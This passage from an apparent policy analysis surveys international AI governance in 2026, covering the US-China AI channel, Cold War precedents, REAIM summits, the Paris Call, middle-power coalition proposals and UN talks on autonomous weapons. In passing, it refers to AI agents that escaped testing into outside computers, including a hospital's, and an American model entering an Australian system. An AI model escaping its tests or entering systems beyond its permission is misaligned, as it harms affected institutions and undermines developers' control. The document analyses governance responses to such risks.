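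This is a good reason to use the channel before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is about the need for regular contact. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the governments could start by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though EconoTimes reports that he also expected distrust to get in the way. On 10 November, Bessent said the countries were still establishing the channel (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

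### Lonergan's analysis and the Cold War models

Lonergan, writing in November 2026, judges the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. In her view, both governments want the military advantages of AI but worry about what it could do in a crisis between nuclear powers. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation, lost trust and escalation. If both governments sincerely fear these outcomes, each benefits when the other understands it better, even while they compete.

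She uses evidence from the Cold War to examine when such measures work, and cautions that AI and today's politics each bring new difficulties and opportunities. The best-known models are the 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which served different purposes.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. It was a teletype link rather than a telephone, so each side wrote in its own language and had time to translate and think. The agreement specified the equipment and the route, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The agreement set no threshold for using the line beyond "emergency", which worked because the leaders themselves decided when to write. During the Arab-Israeli war of June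 1967, for example, the United States used the line to explain the movements of its warships in the Mediterranean.

An AI incident may develop too quickly, and its beginnings may be too unclear, for officials to wait for a president's decision. They would have to act under standing instructions, which need a threshold for action. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Unlike that agreement, the September texts do not specify what triggers an alert or what the sender must do next.

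The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement covered dangerous conduct as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. Without giving up any ships or patrol routes, the two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and would use standard signals to show what they were doing. Naval officers from both sides would meet every year to review how the agreement was being carried out.

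An AI version might ban AI-driven interference with hospitals or with the computers that control nuclear weapons, and have specialists meet each year to review incidents. It would require more of both governments than an alert line would, because they would have to agree on which conduct was dangerous.

Responsibility was also easier to establish under the naval agreement than it is with AI. A captain could see the other ship, photograph it and identify its flag, whereas investigators may need weeks to trace a cyber intrusion, and even then may not know whether a person or an AI agent chose the target. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation, however. In 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters where the Soviet Union disputed the Americans' right to sail.

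### Objections to a two-power start

Critics can fairly say that none of this slows either country down. Supporters reply that a warning line is meant to prevent accidental war, and that governments can have one without first settling their rivalry. Bessent made a similar argument after Shenzhen, saying that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. The absence of limits is probably part of why Washington agreed.

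The reply works for crises but is weak on loss of control, because an alert goes out only after a system has escaped. An exchange on testing before release could do more, since it might help each country's developers catch dangerous behaviour earlier. But it could also make racing more attractive. In the worked example, once the risk was low enough, each state raced regardless of what the other did. A safer race is still better for both states than a more dangerous one, but it may be harder to stop.

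The lack of verification matters less for alerts than for pledges about weapons. A country that receives a warning can examine its own computers, and if a promised warning never comes, it is little worse off than it would have been without the channel. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is harder to check, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it, and the side that breaks the promise may be able to act faster. If voluntary measures come first to build trust and checks follow later, as supporters propose, a commander would have to accept a disadvantage without knowing whether the other side was keeping its promise. Partly for this reason, some members of the US Congress want inspections.

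Russia's absence leaves a gap for nuclear weapons and battlefield autonomy. Even a perfect line between Washington and Beijing would not help with a false alarm between Washington and Moscow. Smaller countries also have an interest. In the Australian case, an American model got into an Australian system, and Canberra would not have learned anything about it through a channel between the United States and China.

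Supporters can answer that two-country arrangements often spread. France and Britain each set up direct links with Moscow within a few years of the American hotline. Three-way talks are also possible. China's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that it was in contact with Russia and the United States about a trilateral summit, according to a Sputnik headline, and BigGo Finance reported that Trump was very confident about such a meeting. Neither report lists AI as a topic for the summit. China also promotes global institutions for AI, so it does not treat talks with Washington as a substitute for them. Starting with two powers makes most sense for dangers from the most capable models, because the United States and China hold most of the means to build them. Talks on nuclear warning systems would have to include Russia early.

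The last worry is that the arrangement depends on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and quotes Trump on his "very special relationship" with Xi. Bessent said in his November speech that the two presidents' relationship now defines relations between their countries. The Geneva talks show the danger, because the format that Biden and Xi began in 2024 did not outlast Biden's presidency, and the governments took more than two years to hold another official AI dialogue.

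Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful after the September visit. He said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone could. China's September text partly supports him. It records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but gives no date.

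The Incidents at Sea agreement survived several changes of leader in the United States and the Soviet Union, partly because naval officers ran it and the text required them to meet every year. The AI channel between the United States and China does not yet have a text requiring regular meetings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. But a named office in each capital and a fixed date for officials to review incidents would do more than another summit to keep the channel open after the two leaders leave office.

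## Begin with the states that are willing

Governments outside the US-China talks can set rules for themselves without waiting for either country. They may hope that the major powers will join later, or that the rules will influence those powers even if they don't. Most that have tried this are middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Canada, which have advanced industries and some diplomatic influence but cannot settle the matter alone. They began with military AI in 2023 and have since added frontier models.

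### How a smaller group could change what others do

Testing is probably the easiest thing to share. Few governments can examine a frontier model well, and those that cannot must take the developer's word for how dangerous it is. If several testing bodies use the same methods, each can rely on the others' findings, and a company whose model fails tests in both London and Singapore will find it harder to dismiss the results.

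Companies can also spread a standard abroad. A developer with customers in many countries may find it cheaper to build one model to the strictest standard than to maintain several versions. This works best for safeguards built in during training, because every customer gets them. It works less well for duties that a company can confine to one country, such as registering a product. A company that dislikes a rule can also keep its product out of that market. This process has little effect on military systems, since an army that commissions its own targeting software doesn't need foreign customers.

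Supply chains give a group more forceful leverage. AI developers depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories, and South Korean companies that make most of the high-speed memory in AI processors. But governments have already used much of this leverage against China. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Using this leverage against the United States would be riskier, because American companies make parts that ASML needs, and Washington could withhold them.

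A small group of states can also prepare a text that others may accept after a crisis. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published nonbinding guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that might cross borders. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, negotiators drew on them and finished a binding convention on early notification by September. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on the day it opened for signature. An AI testing standard or a channel for communicating about incidents might spread as quickly after a disaster if a few states had already tried it, though limits on weapons or models would probably spread less easily.

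### Three summits on military AI

The longest-running effort is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits that the Netherlands started. None of the three resulting documents is legally binding.

In February 2023, the states that endorsed the Call to Action from REAIM (2023) at The Hague promised little. They agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for military decisions made with AI, and invited one another to write national rules. They also recognised that adopting AI too slowly could put an army at a disadvantage. The United States and China endorsed the call, but Russia did not.

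The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more specific Blueprint for Action. In REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), states called for legal reviews, rigorous testing, and human judgement and control over the use of force. They also called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 endorsing countries, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The United States was among them. China attended but declined to endorse the blueprint.

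China objected mainly to the nuclear wording in the Seoul text, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Yet two months later, in Lima, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul wording was broader because it also covered the information that reaches a leader. That difference may explain China's refusal, although Beijing may also have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

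The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, dealt with putting these principles into practice. In the Pathways to Action, REAIM participants called for armed forces to test each AI system for defined uses, train its operators, review its legality and keep records that let investigators trace a decision. They recommended that states voluntarily exchange information and suggested that states consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. They also warned that rapid advances, possibly including superintelligence, could outpace the methods for checking that systems are reliable.

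Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended the summit signed the declaration there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still without the United States, China or Russia. The new text dropped the call for human control over nuclear decisions that China had disliked, but this did not win China back. States also left out a permanent forum for dialogue that an expert commission had recommended, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore research school.

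There is some evidence that the major powers left because the texts became more practical. However, Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports the view of a Chinese analyst, Jin, that Beijing found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, which suggests the opposite complaint. Washington's policy had also changed. Just Security describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that replaced "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and limited constraints on military AI to "any lawful use". Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* adds that strained relations between the United States and its allies made other governments reluctant to sign statements that a great power might oppose.

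Two weeks after A Coruña, the United States and China did endorse a more general declaration on secure and trustworthy AI at a summit in New Delhi. AFP's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported dozens of signatories.

### The American declaration on military AI

At the first REAIM summit, the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains its ten measures one by one. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the declaration. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences. Every system should have a well-defined use, and armed forces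 should test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly.

The measures gave outsiders little to inspect. A state's own defence staff should be able to audit how its systems were made, but Steene and Jenks stress that this gives nobody else the right to do so. Endorsing states promised to publish "appropriate information" about how they carried out the measures, but each could decide what was appropriate. Some measures came from existing Pentagon policy, so the declaration meant less change for the American military than for others.

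By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. At a meeting that month, the endorsing states planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. The process stopped after the American administration changed in 2025.

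This is a fair argument for letting middle powers lead. The REAIM summits lost American support too, but their other sponsors could carry on. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the declaration's training and advisory work. REAIM will first need a host for its next summit, since the A Coruña summit ended without a plan for one.

### A binding convention that leaves out defence

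The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks and give people a remedy for serious harm. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK, Israel, Japan and the EU. China and Russia have not signed.

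The convention's third article excludes most of the activities that matter for military risk. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore would not govern an autonomous weapon or a nuclear warning system, but it might cover a test from which an agent escaped into a hospital's computers. These exemptions probably made it easier for the United States and Israel to sign.

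According to the Council of Europe, the convention will enter into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. No single state can block it, as one can with the nuclear test-ban treaty. But the low threshold gives states no reason to ratify quickly, and two years after the first signatures only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member state, had ratified it.

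### Shared testing and the Paris Call

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government testing bodies. It began in November 2024 under another name, as a network of AI safety institutes. In its first joint exercise, members ran the same tests on a model from Meta to see how far their results agreed. This work is necessary because a common safety limit means little if two laboratories get different results for the same model.

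Britain chairs the network, and its members include the United States, the EU and France, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government answer from September. China is not a member. The network cannot compel a company to submit a model or a government to act on a bad result, which may be why the United States is willing to belong to it. Also in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that fears of losing control did not justify "new global governance", according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary said at the same meeting that his country would seek global AI standards during its G20 presidency in 2027.

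Companies as well as states signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. President Macron of France convened about 50 participants, mostly by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a later list of nine states and nine companies, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

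Developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also committed to build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Including those stages is sensible because the incidents of summer 2026 all happened in testing or development. Governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers.

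The signatories agreed to less on sharing news of incidents. They recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French and Dutch copies of the text also list verification among the urgent needs, but the word does not appear in the Canadian copy. The signatories did not agree on a method of verification.

Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. The complaint is reasonable because the Call sets no shared limit on risk at which a developer would have to stop.

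| Instrument | Who agreed | US, China and Russia | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | US and China | Human accountability, national rules and further talks |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 61 states | US only | Legal reviews, testing, and human control in nuclear decisions |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states | None | Testing, training and audit records; voluntary crisis communication |
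| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | US only; process stopped in 2025 | Ten measures on oversight, testing and shutdown |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | US signed but has not ratified | Binding human rights duties once in force; defence excluded |
| Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | UK, US, EU, France and others | US only | Joint work on testing methods |
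| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | None | Evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and alerts |

### Proposals for a middle-power agreement

These instruments do not try to restrain major powers that have not joined, but some recent proposals would. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that countries unable to win the race to superintelligence are in a weak position. Those that side with a superpower must hope that it avoids a catastrophe and then respects their sovereignty once nobody can oppose it. The paper proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Members would adopt a system of checks like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

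The coalition would start by restricting AI-related trade with countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. Members would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research would trigger penalties and what those penalties would be. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to broad sanctions and economic isolation, and all members would impose them together so that no single country faced retaliation alone. In an extreme case, members could treat a project as an imminent threat and claim a right of self-defence. Washington and Beijing would face increasingly severe consequences for continuing such research, and each would know that the other faced them too.

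In the worked example, a penalty of more than 3 could deter both rivals from cheating at the lower level of risk, provided someone would still impose it after both had cheated. A coalition of other states could impose it.

The coalition would have to penalise both sides, though. Suppose it could impose a penalty of 4 on China but none on the United States. China would then do better to hold back, but the United States would race. The United States would expect 5 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual restraint, and China would expect −10. Beijing would see such a coalition as part of the American effort, with some reason, because many of the countries with the most influence over chips depend on the United States for their defence.

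Washington could also use tariffs or offers of protection to draw members away one at a time, and the first to leave might get the best terms. Heavy penalties for leaving would help hold the coalition together but make governments more hesitant to join. The plan therefore depends on many governments believing that superintelligence threatens their survival before they accept the consequences of opposing their main ally.

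MIRI researchers argue that an agreement can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. This is a good answer to the worry that a small country will refuse to sign, but it is less helpful to a coalition without the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips and run much of the world's cloud computing.

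Under other proposals, middle powers would gain influence by joining the race. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and others called on mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), they warned that countries without their own models or computing hardware must choose between dependence and weakness. A competitive joint laboratory could give its owners a say in how others build AI. But it would also be another developer at the frontier, which could add to the danger unless it was much more careful than the rest.

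*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, recommends that US allies bargain with Washington. The United States may need their help to stay ahead of China, so they should give it and ask for something in return. They would first try to remain economically and militarily competitive. They would also press for limits on American superintelligence, for example by demanding to see the specifications for AI in the US government and insisting that military AI obey international law. The essay argues that success at either aim would be enough. But the allies would have to get their terms early, because their bargaining power would shrink once the United States no longer needed help. The bargain would also give China more reason to speed up.

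### Whether the signatories build the systems

Critics can argue that these agreements leave out important states and may change very little among members that would have behaved well anyway. Russia has endorsed none of the military texts, and the United States and China are absent from the two newest agreements, A Coruña and the Paris Call. Israel had endorsed none of the military AI initiatives by September 2024, according to Carnegie Council (2024), although it was already using AI on the battlefield in Gaza.

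But some of the signatories do build such systems. Ukraine and Turkey are both on the A Coruña list. Ukraine uses AI in a major war, and Turkey exports armed drones. The frontier AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, although the US government didn't. Their promise to keep a means of shutdown applies to some of the most capable models in the world, but not to Google's models or any Chinese ones.

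The clearest effect so far has been on diplomacy. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the summits and the Political Declaration helped prepare for action at the UN. After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution in late 2024. This let states that had not attended the summits join the discussion. But the United States voted against the follow-up resolution a year later.

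There is much less evidence that armies have changed what they do. Horowitz and Kahn describe governments deploying AI under a patchwork of policies, or none, while diplomacy falls behind. No government appears to have withdrawn a weapon because of a REAIM text. Weak wording has not won every government's support either. Carnegie Council called the Seoul principles the lowest common denominator, yet about 30 of the governments represented at the Seoul summit did not endorse them.

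Even so, Horowitz and Kahn think waiting for the United States and China would be a mistake. A Dutch commander who understands when a targeting program fails will make fewer errors, regardless of what Chinese commanders know. Shared testing and training can therefore benefit the states that take part even if no others join, though this does not apply to the danger of superintelligence.

The Paris Call will be an early test of how far a willing group can influence outsiders. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If OpenAI and Anthropic do so, their customers and foreign regulators could ask Google or a Chinese developer for the same figures. The signatories have not set a date for the first results.

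## Bring in every state through the United Nations

The United Nations has 193 members, but only 61 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint on military AI, and 45 have signed the A Coruña text. Supporters of universal talks argue that the other governments should help write the rules because the results will affect them too.

AI can harm countries that have no AI industry. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Few of the people exposed to these weapons live in countries that could be included in a meeting of AI powers.

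States are also more likely to resist rules that a few others wrote for everyone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all other parties from having them. India calls this discriminatory and has never joined. If the United States and China wrote an AI treaty alone, other governments could make the same complaint. Under MIRI's draft, for example, most of them would have to accept later rules they could not block.

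The UN is the only standing security forum where the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel all meet with every other country. That makes it a good place to talk, but the talks may not produce a rule. Autonomous weapons are the best test of whether they can, because governments have discussed them at the UN since 2014, longer than any other military use of AI.

### Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

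The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It has five protocols, each on one type of weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a proposal. The CCW has 128 parties, but more than 60 UN members have never joined.

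An expert group open to all the parties drafts the text. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The final phrase let governments work on a text while they disagreed about whether it would ever bind them. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session.

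Most states in the talks favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would probably be regulated, because its crew knows what it will shoot at and few civilians are likely to be nearby. A drone that searches a town for people who match a description could be banned.

Governments disagree about how much to ban. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. He would also prohibit any system whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The expert group's rolling text of May 2025 was narrower. It described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without an operator's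 intervention. States would not use such a weapon if by its nature it could not comply with the law of war. For all other autonomous weapons, they would preserve "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by limiting the types of target and the area and length of an operation.

The ban in that version would have added little, since the law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The requirement of human control would have added more, because an army would have had to decide in advance what a drone could seek and attack, where and for how long, even if the drone would have found more targets without those limits. But "context-appropriate" is so vague that two armies could accept the phrase and still fight quite differently.

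In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed. On 5 September 2026 the group adopted a final text by consensus among 128 states, as the Dutch foreign minister announced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), called the agreed definition a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Magnus Løvold, who follows the talks for the organisation Lex International, thought the group had heavily watered down its report under pressure from the United States and Russia. Both descriptions are fair, because governments cannot regulate a weapon until they agree on what it is, and they reached that agreement by weakening the rules attached to the definition.

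### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years, at which they can authorise negotiations on a new protocol. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reports. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned in a joint appeal in August that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

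Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia slowed the start with an opening-day dispute over the rights of observers, and delegates had no agreed agenda until they settled it, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

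Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the mandate through the week.

| Time | What states would do in the next round of talks |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Perhaps only "consider and formulate"; perhaps an "instrument or instruments" in place of a protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
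| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first on the presumption that it would be a protocol, then without it |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and about a dozen states had wanted a one-year deadline. By two in the morning, its supporters had already given up the promise of a treaty. Russia then reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were dropped. Delegates in the corridors told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If that was true, no concession from other states could have won the delegation's agreement.

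The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be legally binding. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed the talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

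Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements for one. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on weapons that target people. Their worry is well founded, since the decision in 2028 will also need consensus and the states that objected in 2026 can object again.

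The consensus rule also explains why a government that opposes new law might value the CCW. In October 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said his country was committed to the CCW and welcomed the expert group's work on autonomous weapons. As long as states negotiate on these weapons there, they cannot adopt a rule without Russia's consent.

However, in 1995 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The major powers could accept that ban because they had little need for these weapons. Autonomous drones are harder to give up because armies already rely on them and expect to rely on them more.

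### Votes in the General Assembly

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of the major powers. The First Committee, which includes every member, votes on disarmament resolutions first, usually in early November, and the full Assembly votes about a month later. These resolutions do not oblige states to change their weapons, but the Assembly can use them to order a report, start talks or call a conference to write a treaty.

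The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In 2024 the Assembly's First Committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), and the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots.

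The full Assembly gave the resolution more votes than the committee did in both 2024 and 2025, partly because some delegations had missed the committee vote. In 2024, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada accounted for the whole rise from 161 to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Support in committee votes has barely changed in three years, although the positions of the major powers have changed more.

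| State | 2023, First Committee | 2024, full Assembly | 2025, full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Not against | Abstained |
| India | Against | Not against | Probably for |
| Israel | Abstained | Not against | Against |

The 2023 positions of Russia, China, India and Israel come from Computer Weekly. For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that voted against or abstained. India probably voted in favour, because it is not among them and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that it explained its vote in the committee.

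The United States reversed its position when the administration changed. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes American diplomats on why they opposed a companion resolution on military AI that they had supported a year earlier. The resolution asked for little more than three days of informal talks, but the diplomats said they feared a first step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

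Russia holds that existing law is enough. In an earlier CCW paper that JURIST cites, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel has also long maintained that existing law is adequate and that the CCW is the right forum. India has also preferred the CCW, and it opposed the 2023 resolution partly because it did not want a second process in New York to compete with the one in Geneva.

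China's position is the hardest to infer from its votes. It says it supports a binding ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 paper defined these as weapons that are lethal, operate without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A state could therefore ban everything that fits this definition and keep every drone it owns, which makes China's support for a treaty less valuable than it sounds.

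The large majorities can also be misleading, because the sponsors asked for little. The 2024 resolution opened informal consultations in New York to all UN members, and 96 states attended them in May 2025. The 2025 resolution did not order another round. Instead, it called on the parties to the CCW to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", returning the subject to the forum where Russia and the United States could block it. Stop Killer Robots found it "extremely disappointing" that the Assembly had not called for immediate treaty negotiations.

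A stronger resolution gets fewer votes. Also in 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that contain AI. The United States, Russia, the UK and France all voted against, although each had already voluntarily said in some form that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, which covered communications as well as the decision itself, or to its wording about the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons.

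### The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and Guterres's call

The UN deals with civilian AI separately. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for it, neither of which can adopt binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's benefits and risks without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss such evidence, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

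The United States had let the panel be created, but in February 2026 it voted against the Assembly's appointment of the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it, and the appointments passed 117 to 2. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

A panel of this kind could still help with the race between major powers. In the worked example, governments that disagreed about the risk of catastrophe needed different things from an agreement. If scientists from both countries could agree on the evidence, their governments might at least argue about the same danger. The panel and the Dialogue would be more useful if the Assembly had not confined them to non-military AI. Their remit covers an agent that escapes from a company's test, but not one that an army has built to attack computer networks. For military AI, the Assembly arranged the three days of informal talks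 that the United States voted against.

In September 2026, heads of AI companies took their concerns to the UN Security Council, at the same meeting where Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected new global governance. The Council is the one UN body that can impose duties on every state. In 2004, for example, it required all governments to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could similarly require governments to ban people from using AI to make a pathogen, since none of its five permanent members gains from such an attack. But each of the five has a veto, so the Council could not restrain an American, Chinese or Russian programme against that government's will.

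On 23 November 2026, two days after the Review Conference ended, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. That is very fast for the UN, where the talks on autonomous weapons have taken twelve years, but slow given the pace of AI progress in the British government's cyber tests. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

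### China's proposals for global governance

China presents itself as the major power that wants the UN in charge. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China supported discussions on an international AI institution within the UN framework, said that all countries should have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups of states. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai, that would help coordinate rules and technical standards and give developing countries better access to AI. Li warned that AI could otherwise become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

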